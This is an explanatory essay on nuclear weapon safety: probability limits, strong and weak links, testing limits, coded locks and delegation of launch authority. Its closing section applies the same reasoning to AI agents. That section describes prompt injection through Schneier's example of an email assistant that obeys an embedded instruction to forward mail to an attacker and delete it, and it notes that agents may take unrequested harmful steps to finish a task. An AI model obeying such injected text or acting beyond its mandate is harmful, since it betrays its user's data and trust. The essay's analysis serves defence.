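The numerical limits on accidental detonation go back to a letter of 14 March 1968 from Carl Walske, chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, which connected the Defense Department with the Atomic Energy Commission. Before then, a typical requirement limited the probability of a premature detonation to one in a million but didn't specify whether this meant per weapon, per year or per accident.

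Walske worried that people might read the one-in-a-million figure as the risk for each weapon. An arsenal of 10,000 weapons would then have about a one-in-100 chance of an accidental nuclear detonation, which no official could have defended. Stevens recalls that Sandia had intended the figure to apply to each accident. Walske kept it for accidents and added a much stricter figure for everyday conditions, one in a billion per weapon. This put the risk for 10,000 weapons at one in 100,000, which seemed politically acceptable.

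The current limits, as Brewer gives them, are:

| Situation | Limit on the chance of an unintended nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
| Normal conditions | One in a billion per weapon lifetime |
| Accident | One in a million per credible accident |
| Until the weapon arms near its target | One in 1,000 for a bomb, one in 10,000 for a missile warhead |

The last limit is much looser. This makes sense because by then somebody has ordered an attack, and each safety device is another part that could prevent the weapon from working. A premature detonation on the way to an enemy target would also be less disastrous for the country that launched the weapon than one at its own airbase.

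The date and the two main limits are well established. Stevens reproduces the text of Walske's letter, and the limits in Donnell and Brewer match it. The limits are targets that officials chose, partly for political reasons, rather than measurements of any weapon. Sandia's managers discussed the new criteria in early 1968 but left no record of whether they thought them sensible. Walske expected that adopting the criteria would not increase the time or cost of developing weapons.

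The limits also cover less than the word "never" does. Walske's text concerned component malfunctions in a weapon that had received no signals except specified ones, such as those for monitoring, so it left out theft, mutiny and mistaken orders. The accident limit applies to each accident, so the total risk rises with the number of accidents. If every weapon involved had met the standard, the 32 accidents on the Pentagon's list would together have carried a risk of about one in 31,000, but the older weapons did not meet it.

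### Three subsystems at one in a thousand

Sandia meets the limits by combining at least three safety subsystems, each of which it credits with a failure rate of no more than one in 1,000. In normal conditions, an unintended detonation would require all three to fail:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = one in a billion.

Designers build one of the three for normal conditions only and assume that it gives no protection in an accident. The other two have to work in abnormal environments, and together they give

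1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = one in a million.

The Drell panel, in the passage Mello quotes, applied the same reasoning to strong links. It judged that a single strong link had less than a one in 1,000 chance of failing over a broad range of accidents, so a weapon needed two independent strong links to reach one in a million. The weak link was included to handle extreme heat and crushing, which might defeat the strong links.

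These multiplications would understate the risk if the subsystems shared even a rare cause of failure. If a tenth of each subsystem's failures in accidents had a cause that also defeated the other, the combined risk would be about one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit. If they shared only one failure in a thousand, the risk would still double to two in a million. Brewer warns against relying on independence without a sufficient technical basis, and notes that people are bad at imagining the many ways things may fail.

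### What tests cannot prove

The obvious way to check a figure of one in 1,000 is to test the subsystem many times. If it fails with probability *p* in each test, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1/1,000, this chance falls to one half after

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.999 ≈ 693 tests.

A subsystem that only just met the limit would therefore pass 693 tests about half the time. Engineers say that such a run gives them 50 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in 1,000. Brewer rounds the number to 700. For 95 per cent confidence, the chance of a clean run has to fall to one in 20, which takes 2,995 tests. Direct tests of the smaller limits would need far more:

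| Failure rate to demonstrate | Clean tests for 50% confidence | Clean tests for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 693,000 | About 3 million |
| One in a billion | About 693 million | About 3 billion |

Fifty per cent confidence is weak. A subsystem that failed an average of once in 230 tries, more than four times the permitted rate, would still pass 693 tests in a row about 5 per cent of the time.

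The tests would also cover only one set of conditions. Fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity could follow one another in 24 different orders. Running 693 tests for each order would take 16,632 tests of one subsystem, even without varying the temperature of the fire or the force of the impact. Tests for abnormal environments often destroy the hardware. Donnell adds that they cost too much, that suitable facilities don't exist, and that no number of tests could cover the uncertainty about possible accidents. Engineers have to build safety into the design because they cannot establish it by testing afterwards.

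Sandia openly acknowledges that ordinary qualification tests cannot prove that a weapon meets the numerical requirements, and one of Brewer's slides has the heading "Nuclear Safety is Asserted". The assertion that a weapon is safe is based on basic physics, limited tests, quality control and expert judgement. In 1968, Sandia set up a separate department that can challenge the assertion at any point in a weapon's life.

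An assertion of this kind can still be well founded. Engineers don't need to run three million fire tests to be confident that a material with a low melting point will melt before one with a high melting point. They can check the melting points with a few tests, and inspectors can check that the factory used the right materials. The evidence for the order of failure is therefore much stronger than one would expect from so few tests. But the figure of one in 1,000 is a judgement about how often something unforeseen will upset that order, and isn't derived from this evidence.

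Such judgements have changed before, when Drell's panel used more detailed computer analysis than earlier reviewers had and concluded that some warheads carried a greater risk of unintended nuclear detonation than experts had believed. Mello, who otherwise criticises the weapon establishment, agrees with it that the problem of accidental electrical firing is solved. The published evidence indicates a large improvement over the Goldsboro bombs, but it cannot show whether the risk of nuclear detonation in an accident is one in a million or one in 100,000.

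The "always" requirement relies on judgement too. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) explains that a weapon in the stockpile usually went through fewer than ten nuclear tests during its development and later life. A weapon that worked only 74 per cent of the time would have about a one in 20 chance of passing ten tests in a row. Engineers can test the non-nuclear parts much more often, but these tests may miss a serious fault. The W80 cruise missile warhead passed non-nuclear tests at low temperature. Then, in a nuclear test just as the warhead was ready for deployment, its first stage produced only a small fraction of the expected yield.

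### The warhead that could not be armed

The W47 shows how a safety device can ruin a weapon's reliability. It was the warhead of the Polaris missile, which American submarines began carrying in 1960. Its designers at the Livermore weapons laboratory had not made it one-point safe by 1958, when the United States stopped nuclear testing for three years. Without tests, they could not develop a new, inherently safe design.

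The designers added a mechanical safing device instead. It kept the warhead from producing a nuclear yield if the explosive went off by accident, and it had to move out of the way during arming. Such devices had worked in other weapons, and Miller and colleagues write that the designers had every confidence in this one. Over time, however, corrosion damaged the mechanism, and in a large number of sampled warheads it failed to complete arming.

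The samples implied that "a large fraction" of all W47 warheads would be duds, and that the number was growing as the warheads aged. Livermore found no practical way to repair the device. It replaced the warhead's first stage with one already known to be one-point safe, and ran a nuclear test to certify the new combination.

The basic facts are fairly firm, because Miller and colleagues worked at Livermore and were describing a failure of the laboratory's own warhead. They were also arguing for continued nuclear testing, so they had a reason to stress a problem that began with a testing halt. They don't give the share of duds. Later accounts put it at between 50 and 75 per cent, but those figures are much less certain than the fault itself.

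The W47's safing device disabled the warhead from the day it left the factory. The warhead could work only if the device moved correctly after years in storage, so corrosion that jammed the mechanism would cause a dud. A weak link disables a weapon only in an accident, so no part of it has to move to make the weapon usable.

Both strong links must operate before a weapon can detonate, so Sandia's system can still produce a dud if either one fails. Requiring two links instead of one roughly doubles the chance of a dud from this cause.

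Brewer also recommends limiting the conflict by giving safety and reliability failures different causes within the same strong link. A broken small part might prevent the link from operating, for example, but should not weaken the shutter that blocks stray energy. Engineers can then improve the working parts without reconsidering the whole safety case.

A dud is also hard to notice. The faulty W47s showed no outward sign of trouble, so only a launch or an inspection could have revealed the fault. Ageing makes inspection especially important for the "always" requirement. Mello quotes the physicist Ray Kidder, who told senators that corrosion and decaying materials reduce a warhead's reliability but not its safety.

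Since 1968, the official standard has required one-point safety without the help of a mechanical safing device. If the weapon's high explosive detonates at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must be less than one in a million. A weapon that meets this standard doesn't need a safing device that could jam and stop it from working when intended, as happened with the W47.

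Other safety measures still reduce a weapon's performance. Insensitive high explosive is much less likely to go off in a crash or fire, but it releases less energy, so the weapon has a lower yield or weighs more. John Immele, who directed weapon technology at Los Alamos, told a public hearing in 1994 that a crack in this explosive can sometimes stop the detonation from spreading. Designers had also spent at least 15 years studying "super-safe" weapons that would keep the plutonium and explosive apart until arming, much as the old capsules did. Kidder pointed out in 1991 that this work had produced nothing practical, and such complicated designs might well be unreliable.

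The panel's report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), described military effectiveness and safety as "often somewhat at odds". Strong and weak links eased that conflict more than most measures. The first weapons with the complete system entered the stockpile in 1977, but in 1990 the panel was still urging the government to install it in all the others.

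## Who asks for "always", who asks for "never", and who decides

By 1972 Sandia's engineers had worked out how to keep a nuclear weapon from detonating in a fire or a crash, but the air force kept older weapons without that protection on its alert bombers until 1990. The delay had little to do with engineering. The engineers understood how the weapons could detonate by accident, but the air force controlled them and worried more that they would fail to detonate when needed.

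### Commanders and engineers

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the civilian Atomic Energy Commission control of American nuclear weapons. Schlosser's *Command and Control* describes how the armed services gradually took them over. At a storage site in Killeen, Texas, in 1950, the commission had 11 employees and the military had 500, including every guard. By 1959 the services had custody of all the hydrogen bombs at their own bases, and the weapons laboratories had become their suppliers. The services set the requirements for each weapon, and laboratories that competed for their contracts hesitated to criticise them.

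Commanders had good reasons to care about "always", because their job was to strike back within minutes of a surprise attack and a safety device could stop them. The batteries in early coded locks tended to run down without warning, which left the weapon locked. When civilians pressed for such locks in the early 1960s, the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness". That is a fair description of a lock, but it is too strong as a general rule, since removing the lanyards that pulled the pins at Goldsboro promised to help with both.

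Engineers and commanders would have to answer for different errors, so they could have wanted different balances even if they had agreed on every fact. They also disagreed about the facts. In *MAD Fiction* (2014), a review of Schlosser's book, former missile launch officer Bruce Blair cites a document Schlosser obtained that listed at least 1,200 weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. Sandia's Robert Peurifoy, who later led the campaign for safer weapons, said he had not known about many of the accidents because he had no access to the reports.

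Sandia was also divided. William Stevens did not think accidents were a grave threat when he took over its new safety department in 1968, and changed his mind only after reading the accident reports. Peurifoy later wrote that his main disagreements about safety had been with Sandia's senior managers and the civilian agencies above them, rather than with the military.

The historian Alex Wellerstein explains the generals' confidence with the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of the "certainty trough". People who build a technology know its weak points, and outsiders distrust it. Those in between, who use and depend on it, are the most certain because they see the reassuring results without the doubts behind them. The idea describes the air force well, but it doesn't show who was right about the risk.

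### Peurifoy's campaign

The numerical safety limits of 1968 did not by themselves make weapons already in service any safer. Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973 and read all the accident reports he could find, which, he recalled, "scared the hell out of me". He required strong and weak links in every new design. With his vice-president, Glenn Fowler, he also proposed that the government refit or retire many of the older weapons.

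Sandia's managers heard the proposal in February 1974. Some were indifferent and others opposed it. The opponents argued that a refit would imply that Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the work would take money from research. A general at the Atomic Energy Commission heard the same briefing in April and did nothing.

Fowler then put the recommendations in a letter, so officials could no longer claim they hadn't been told. One of the angriest replies came from Don Cotter, who in 1955 had wanted a second safety switch in sealed weapons. Now an official in Washington, he told the engineers, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe." The government commissioned a series of studies.

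Starting in 1975, Stan Spray, who ran Sandia's tests of burned and crushed components, showed visiting officials charred circuit boards that had begun to conduct electricity. According to Stevens, about 5,000 people had attended these briefings by 1990. Most were receptive, according to Spray, but the older weapons stayed in service.

New weapons were easier to change. The air force accepted the safety devices if they required no changes to its aircraft, no extra work for crews and no air force money. Peurifoy refused to approve the release of any new weapon without them. When the Strategic Air Command finally agreed to put coded locks in its bombs to protect against misuse, its bombers needed new control boxes. Peurifoy quietly had a unique-signal generator built into the boxes, which helped to protect against accidents too.

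The Mark 28 bomb, which headed Sandia's list of dangerous weapons in 1977, shows how slowly the refits went. In 1979 the Defense Department agreed to modify it, provided the cost did not interfere with buying new weapons. Work began in 1984 and stopped a year later because the money ran out.

The White House budget office put the cost of refitting the two most common air force bombs at $360 million. At the time, the air force planned to spend at least $10 billion on cruise missiles for its B-52s. If an accidental detonation would have done $100 billion of damage, the refit would have paid for itself by reducing the chance of one by 0.36 percentage points over the bombs' remaining life. The quarrel over money therefore depended largely on the existing risk, which neither side could measure. An official who put it at one in a million would have thought the refit a waste, while one who took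 Goldsboro as a guide would have thought it cheap.

Two accidents in the same week of September 1980 gave the engineers new examples. At Grand Forks, North Dakota, a B-52 loaded with nuclear missiles caught fire on the ground, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. The director of the Livermore laboratory later told senators in a closed hearing that if the wind had been different, the result could have been "worse than Chernobyl". A few days after the fire, the Titan II missile exploded at Damascus.

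The Damascus accident showed that a tool dropped during routine maintenance could destroy a missile carrying a nine-megaton warhead, but not that the warhead had come close to detonating. Investigators at Goldsboro could list the safety devices that had operated during the fall, but the Damascus explosion provides no comparable count of steps towards a nuclear detonation. Blair cites a model in which a full detonation would have killed or injured a few thousand people nearby, and adds that fallout could have killed hundreds of thousands, depending on the weather. These figures don't measure how likely a detonation was.

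By the late 1980s the air force had better arguments for waiting. Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer who led a government review in 1988, recalled officers telling him that the air force had improved fire protection and that the few remaining old weapons would leave service within months. Serious accidents had also become rarer, with 31 between 1950 and 1968 and only one afterwards. But Sandia's managers had already argued in 1974 that replacements were coming, and 14 years later the Strategic Air Command was still loading its alert bombers with about 1,000 short-range missiles that carried one of the disputed warhead types.

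Moe's report severely criticised this missile programme, with little immediate effect. Senator John Glenn visited Sandia in spring 1989, and Peurifoy got half an hour with him. Glenn took the matter to the energy secretary, James Watkins, who had known nothing about it. According to Moe, Watkins responded that an accident would be "really embarrassing to the president", and he promised to raise it with the defence secretary, Dick Cheney. The *Washington Post* ran articles the following spring, and Cheney took the missiles off the alert bombers in June 1990. Drell's panel supported the engineers that December.

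The technical evidence had been available since the mid-1970s, but it had only now reached officials who could give orders and would suffer politically if they ignored it. The Cold War was also ending, so the air force gave up less by lowering readiness than it would have in 1974.

### Coded locks and pairs of people

The services had resisted controls on deliberate use even more openly. President Kennedy worried about American weapons stationed with NATO allies, and the National Security Archive recounts that he stopped sending more until plans for locks were under way. Officials' fears included an ally seizing a weapon and "a psychotic attempt to fire one". In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. Sandia had first called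 the locks "prescribed action links". According to Schlosser, officials changed "prescribed" to "permissive", hoping to appease the military.

*Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares how nuclear states would order a strike. It distinguishes the enabling code that opens such a lock from an authentication code, which proves that an order comes from somebody entitled to give it. It also separates the authority to use a weapon from the physical ability to do so. A soldier guarding an unlocked bomb has the ability to use it without the authority, and locking the bomb removes that ability.

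A locked weapon cannot detonate without its code, just as the early bombs could not detonate without their removable capsule. But a code can travel by radio in seconds, so the delay in peacetime is much smaller. The lock also adds a new way for the weapon to fail in war. If an attack has a 10 per cent chance of cutting communications before the code arrives, a locked weapon will be useless in 10 per cent of attacks, even if everything inside it works.

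Blair describes how the air force handled this tradeoff on its bombers. Locks protected the bombs in storage, but when crews loaded them onto alert aircraft, they set those locks to zero and relied on a coded cockpit switch that controlled the bomb bay. A thief who reached an alert aircraft would therefore not have faced a lock on the bomb itself. Officials also rated every lock by how long a person would need to get around it, which is a more realistic standard than whether anyone could.

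The two-person rule splits the ability to act between two people so that neither can act alone. Lewis and Tertrais list several versions, such as requiring both people to act at the same moment or giving each of them half of a code. Nearly all nuclear states claim to use some form of the rule. As with requiring two sensors to agree, it makes unauthorised use less likely but also makes a valid order more likely to fail, because either person may not carry out their part.

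The Minuteman missile force uses a more elaborate arrangement, because an attack might kill most of the people who have to agree to a launch. Five crews of two control a squadron of 50 missiles, and each crew can "vote" to launch. Two votes launch the missiles promptly. If only one crew votes, a timer starts, and the whole squadron launches at least 30 minutes later unless another crew vetoes it. The other crews' silence during that time serves as evidence that they are dead. When all the crews are alive, any of the other four can stop a single rogue crew. If an attack has killed the others, the last crew can still carry out a valid order after the delay.

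### The disputed row of zeros

The best-known story about nuclear locks comes from Blair, who served as a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) claimed that the Strategic Air Command had installed the locks that Robert McNamara wanted, then set the codes to eight zeros so that the locks could not delay a launch. The launch checklist required crews to make sure that nobody had dialled in any digit but zero. By Blair's account, McNamara had believed for decades that the locks worked, and was "absolutely shocked and outraged" to hear about the zeros.

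The air force denies that anyone ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the military gave this answer when the House Armed Services Committee asked whether the claim was true.

Blair (2015) answered from the air force's own documents. A technical manual of June 1973 states that the eight code switches in the launch centre "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions. Blair found no step for entering a code in the 1973 launch checklist. The crew only had to turn a switch, which suggests that the zeros were not just a resting position from which the crew would dial the real code in war. The manual of March 1978 tells the crew to enter an unlock code before turning the switch.

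The Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 explains the change. The command wanted fewer crews, and therefore wanted to let one officer sleep on duty. To prevent the other from misusing the missiles, it removed the enabling code from the launch centres and arranged for the code to arrive with the launch order. (Crews had been sleeping on duty anyway, Blair adds, in violation of the two-person rule.)

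These documents strongly support Blair's central point, that before 1977 the crews already had everything they needed to enable their missiles. They also make the zeros likely, although the air force could be relying on a narrow definition of "code". But they don't support everything in his original story. Kennedy's memorandum covered weapons in NATO commands, so leaving missiles in Montana unlocked did not break that order. The documents also don't show why someone chose zeros, and Blair's claim that commanders wanted to circumvent the safeguard rests mainly on his own testimony. A single officer could not have launched a missile just by knowing the digits, because the two-person rule and the voting system still applied.

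### When nobody can reach the president

A coded lock guards against a rogue officer because the officer needs the code from someone higher up. An enemy can exploit the same dependence by killing the leaders, which strategists call decapitation. According to the National Security Archive, McNamara proposed one expensive solution in November 1963, a command post 3,500 feet below the Pentagon designed to survive several direct hits by bombs of 200 to 300 megatons. The government never built it.

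One answer was to delegate the authority to use nuclear weapons. Eisenhower's 1957 instructions, quoted by Feaver and Geers in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, allowed the armed forces to use them in certain circumstances if there was no time for a presidential decision. Eisenhower wrote parts of the instructions himself. Between his presidency and Gerald Ford's, up to seven senior commanders held some authority of this kind. Before Lyndon Johnson's advisers revised it in 1968, one plan provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing, even if China had no part in the attack. The government reportedly planned to withdraw at least some of the delegations in 1976, and nobody outside the government knows whether any remain.

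Feaver and Geers give other arguments for delegation besides protection against decapitation. It costs almost nothing, and it is faster than the constitutional line of succession, which may pass authority to a cabinet member who has never seen the war plans. The president can set the conditions in advance and take the authority back if communications return.

The main argument against delegation is that locks cannot enforce those conditions. Delegation is meant for when nobody can reach the president, so the commander must already hold everything needed to issue a launch order. The commander can therefore also make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone further down the chain of command, and the only protection left is the commander's integrity. This applies to a commander the first premise of the argument about bombs, that anything ready to act without outside help is also ready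 to act wrongly without it.

Delegation is easier to defend for some weapons than for others. An air defence missile has only a few minutes to hit a bomber. Missiles launched by mistake would explode mostly in American or Canadian airspace, whereas a mistaken strike on enemy territory could start a war.

Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3*, argues that every nuclear state eventually gives its forces the ability to use the weapons, because somebody has to fire them, so the important choice is when. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, sorts states on this basis:

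| Arrangement | When commanders gain the ability to use the weapons | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delegative control | In peacetime | Accidental or unauthorised use |
| Conditional control | Early in a crisis | Preparations alarm the enemy, and political control weakens as confusion grows |
| Assertive control | Late in a crisis | An enemy's first strike may prevent retaliation |

Arceneaux places Russia and North Korea in the middle row and China in the last. Russia keeps the warheads for its ballistic missiles separate from the missiles in peacetime, but it would probably bring them together and remove the locks early in a crisis. An opponent can therefore raise the risk of nuclear use without crossing Russia's declared red lines. The classification depends on what outsiders can infer about very secret systems, and a state's plans for a crisis are harder to observe than its storage sites.

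Assertive control is the safest of the three for everyone except possibly the state that adopts it, which accepts a greater chance of being unable to answer an attack. This helps explain why states with vulnerable forces find it unattractive. Even a state that keeps tight control in peacetime may lose it once fighting starts. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the danger of unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike, when forces need more freedom to adapt but leaders most need to show restraint.

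Accounts of the Soviet solution conflict. Blair writes that Soviet leaders rejected delegation as foreign to their political culture and built a "dead hand" that automated retaliation. Lewis and Tertrais say the fully automatic version never came into use. The system Russia does have, Perimetr, needs someone to switch it on and keeps a person in the decision. They see it as closer to delegating the decision to a few officers in a bunker than to leaving it to a machine alone.

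A state can also try to launch before the enemy's missiles arrive. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that under such time pressure, a president may fail to answer a real attack or may answer a false warning. It proposes giving the president the option to "decide under attack", which means ordering a response that the forces would carry out later. Waiting improves the evidence, because a nuclear explosion is harder to mistake for something else than a warning signal is. But Blair points out that missiles from Soviet submarines could have reached Washington in about six minutes, so a delayed response requires forces and communications that can survive the initial attack.

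All these arrangements assume that the order at the top is right. American policy has given the president sole authority over nuclear use since 1948, and the two-person rule further down ensures only that the forces obey the proper person. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, examines the usual reasons for sole authority. A crisis may leave no time for a committee, and an enemy might doubt that a committee would retaliate, or might try to kill one of its members. He takes both reasons seriously but thinks specialists dismiss the alternatives too quickly. He also thinks we can't rely on officers to disobey an obviously insane order, because a bad decision in a real crisis may not look insane.

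Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that adversaries regard states that make decisions collectively as less credible. They suggest requiring the president to consult the vice-president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs when time permits, without giving any of them a veto. A surprise attack would suspend the requirement, so it would do little to weaken the "always" side. It would also do little to stop a president who heard their advice and still decided to launch.

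### What the clean record can prove

In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan doubted that good management could make all this reliable. He compared two schools of thought. One holds that organisations can run hazardous technologies safely if they make safety a priority, build in redundancy and learn from mistakes. The other, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", holds that accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to intervene. Sagan added that internal politics also matters, because people protecting their budgets and reputations hide near-accidents that others could have learned from.

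Peurifoy's experience matches this closely. The services withheld accident reports from the engineers who could have used them, and Sandia's managers opposed a refit partly because it would look like admitting a mistake. One objection is that no American nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Some people would have expected at least one such accident by now if they were as likely as Sagan thought.

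The clean record is weak evidence of safety when counted per accident, and not much stronger when counted per year. If the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation had been 10 per cent a year, the probability of 80 years without one would have been only 0.02 per cent, so the record rules that out. At 1 per cent a year, the probability would have been 45 per cent, so the record hardly distinguishes a safe arsenal from one with a better than even chance of a detonation every century. The real risk also changed from year to year, and was presumably highest when bombers on airborne alert carried sealed weapons without strong links.

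The fall in serious accidents after 1968 is better evidence that organisations can improve, because there were enough accidents before then to show a change. Much of the decline probably came from ending airborne alert after the crash in Greenland. The air force became safer mainly by doing less dangerous flying, and gave up some readiness as a result. This is consistent with Sagan's view that such operations are very hard to make reliably safe, but the decline is evidence against the claim that organisations never learn.

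Much of the public case for alarm comes from Schlosser, so it matters whether specialists trust him. Wellerstein was suspicious when he began Schlosser's book, because writers on nuclear accidents tend either to exaggerate or to accept official reassurance. He ended up very impressed and found few outright mistakes. One was confusing the radius and diameter of a part in the Nagasaki bomb. Blair called the book "impressively accurate" and then listed 25 corrections and clarifications. He had argued against high alert for decades and Schlosser's conclusions support that case, so he was not a neutral judge, but the long list suggests that he read critically.

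A senior Russian general who was on duty during the Norwegian rocket alarm in 1995 told Blair that the alarm had ended before anyone contacted Yeltsin, and that Yeltsin later re-enacted the episode to look tough during the war in Chechnya. The familiar version, in which Yeltsin was alerted during the alarm, came mainly from Yeltsin himself. Blair doesn't claim to know which account is true. There was a false alarm in either case, but Yeltsin, who could have ordered a launch, may not have known about it until it was over.

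### Machine learning in warning and command

Most of the current argument about artificial intelligence in nuclear forces concerns the steps before a launch order, and there is much less disagreement about the order itself. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Arms Control Association), sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a launch. He is a retired lieutenant general who previously ran the Pentagon's centre for artificial intelligence.

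American law sets a policy rather than a ban. Under the defence authorisation act of December 2024, it is national policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. A bill introduced in Congress in 2023 would have denied federal money to any system able to launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but that Congress did not pass it.

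In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green expected states to take the greatest risks with automation when they feared that an enemy could destroy their ability to retaliate. The same fear led Eisenhower to delegate authority to commanders, but an automatic system goes further because it doesn't need a surviving commander. They also warned about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it. But they thought that some uses of automation could reduce accidents and give leaders more time to decide.

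Herbert Lin, a Stanford specialist in technology and security, argued in 2025 that officials should weigh each use of software in the nuclear enterprise separately. Software that predicts when a truck needs repair carries little nuclear risk, while software that decides whether a radar track is a missile could contribute to a war. But a modest tool can become influential when people start to rely on it, so its risk may grow without anyone approving a new use.

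Early warning is the hardest case because a program that learns from examples has no real nuclear missile attack to learn from, so its developers have to simulate attacks. They can test it on years of ordinary radar and satellite data, but dangerous false alarms have had unusual causes, such as a rising moon or, in 1979, a training tape that an American warning computer treated as a real attack. Good performance on ordinary data therefore provides little evidence of how the program would handle a real attack or an unusual false alarm.

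A rule that a human must approve the launch protects against such errors only if the human has other evidence. The officers who doubted the Thule radar in 1960 had such evidence because they knew that Khrushchev was in New York. If the same software also selects the president's intelligence reports, and the missiles seem to be six minutes away, the president can give the approval the law requires without an independent way to tell whether the attack is real.

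## Whether the argument carries over to AI systems

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. It acts by itself, unlike a program that labels radar tracks and leaves the action to somebody else. Its developers want it always to do what its user asks, but never to delete files, spend money or break into computers unless somebody with authority has asked for that. These match the always and never requirements for weapons, except that engineers can't locate an agent's trigger on a wiring diagram.

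### From probabilities to actions

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Here zᵢ is the score of token *i*, and T is the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice is. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

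Training determines the scores. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. They then train it on conversations and tasks, which makes it more likely to give responses that people or automatic checks rate highly. Any tendency the model has to delete files or leave them alone comes from a very large number of small adjustments, not from a rule that a programmer wrote.

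Developers make an agent by connecting the model to an ordinary program. When the model writes a command in a set format, the program runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

As a simplified example, suppose an agent has hit an error and can take one of three next steps, with these invented scores:

| Next step | Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature near 0 |
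|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | 5 | 87.6% | 98.2% | 100% |
| Try again | 3 | 11.9% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Delete the data | 0 | 0.6% | 0.004% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature gets rid of the deletions only because training gave another action the highest score. If deletion had scored highest, an agent at a temperature near zero would delete the data every time. A deterministic model can still be wrong, and it will repeat its mistake for every user who sends the same text.

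### The premises, one at a time

For an agent, the argument from the bomb becomes:

1. To help on demand, an agent must already have the skill and the access that a task needs, and lack only a reason to start.
2. That reason has to reach the model as text or some other input.
3. Input that contains no legitimate request for an action can still lead to that action.
4. A working agent therefore has some chance of unwanted action.

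The premise about skill and access is only partly true. Skill is spread through the numbers inside the model, so nobody can store it in another building as crews once stored the nuclear capsule. Access is much easier to remove. An agent without the password to a database can't delete the database, whatever text it produces. As with the capsule, this causes a delay, because somebody has to supply the password when the agent needs it. Some harmful actions require no access, such as writing instructions for making a weapon when a user asks for them.

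The premise about input holds for every language model. A model can't observe who is typing or what that person is entitled to. If a thief takes over an account and sends exactly what the owner would have sent, the model receives the same tokens. By the earlier bound, a model that serves the owner 99 per cent of the time will then also serve the thief 99 per cent of the time.

It is also easier to show that an agent can take a harmful action without a legitimate request than that a bomb can detonate without one. Bomb designers worried mainly about accidents, which do not adapt. An agent that reads e-mail and web pages will encounter text written by people who are trying to trigger it and can make thousands of attempts. A unique signal would not help against them, because an attacker who knows the pattern can copy it. An agent may even take a harmful step that nobody has suggested, because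 it looks like a way to finish its task.

### Instructions and data in one channel

In the 1960s, anyone who played a tone of 2,600 hertz into an American pay phone could make free calls, and a toy whistle from a cereal box produced the right note. Changing the tones didn't solve the problem, as the security specialist Bruce Schneier explains in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), because callers' voices and the commands to the telephone exchange travelled on the same line, so a caller could always imitate a command. Telephone companies fixed this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel.

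Language models have the old telephone system's weakness, because they receive the user's instructions and the material they are working on as one stream of text. Prompt injection attacks exploit this. In Schneier's example, an assistant that handles e-mail receives a message telling it to forward the three most interesting recent e-mails to an attacker and then delete them, and it obeys.

Schneier argues that engineers cannot separate the two channels as the telephone companies did, because a model's usefulness depends on its input changing what it does. He describes this as the model modifying itself, which is a little misleading. Reading an e-mail leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it changes the text from which the model computes its next token, and that is enough for the attack to work.

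Developers mark which text comes from the user and which from a document, and train models to obey only the user. But the model weighs these marks along with everything else in the text, so a persuasive document can sometimes outweigh them. Telephone companies had a stronger safeguard once they moved their control signals to a separate channel from the voice, because no sound a caller made could then reach the controls.

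Under a stricter rule, the assistant would ignore every instruction found in a document. This would stop the attack on the e-mail assistant, but the assistant would also fail when its user said, "Do what my manager asks in her last message." The manager's instruction is legitimate because the user has asked the assistant to follow it. Whether an instruction counts as a demand depends on what the user meant, and the model has to infer that from the same text the attacker can write in.

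The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took a similar position in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form that expects, say, a name. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data to the database separately. The NCSC warned that prompt injection may never have an equivalent remedy, and advised designers to limit the damage a successful attack can do. In December 2025, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and thought a complete solution was unlikely.

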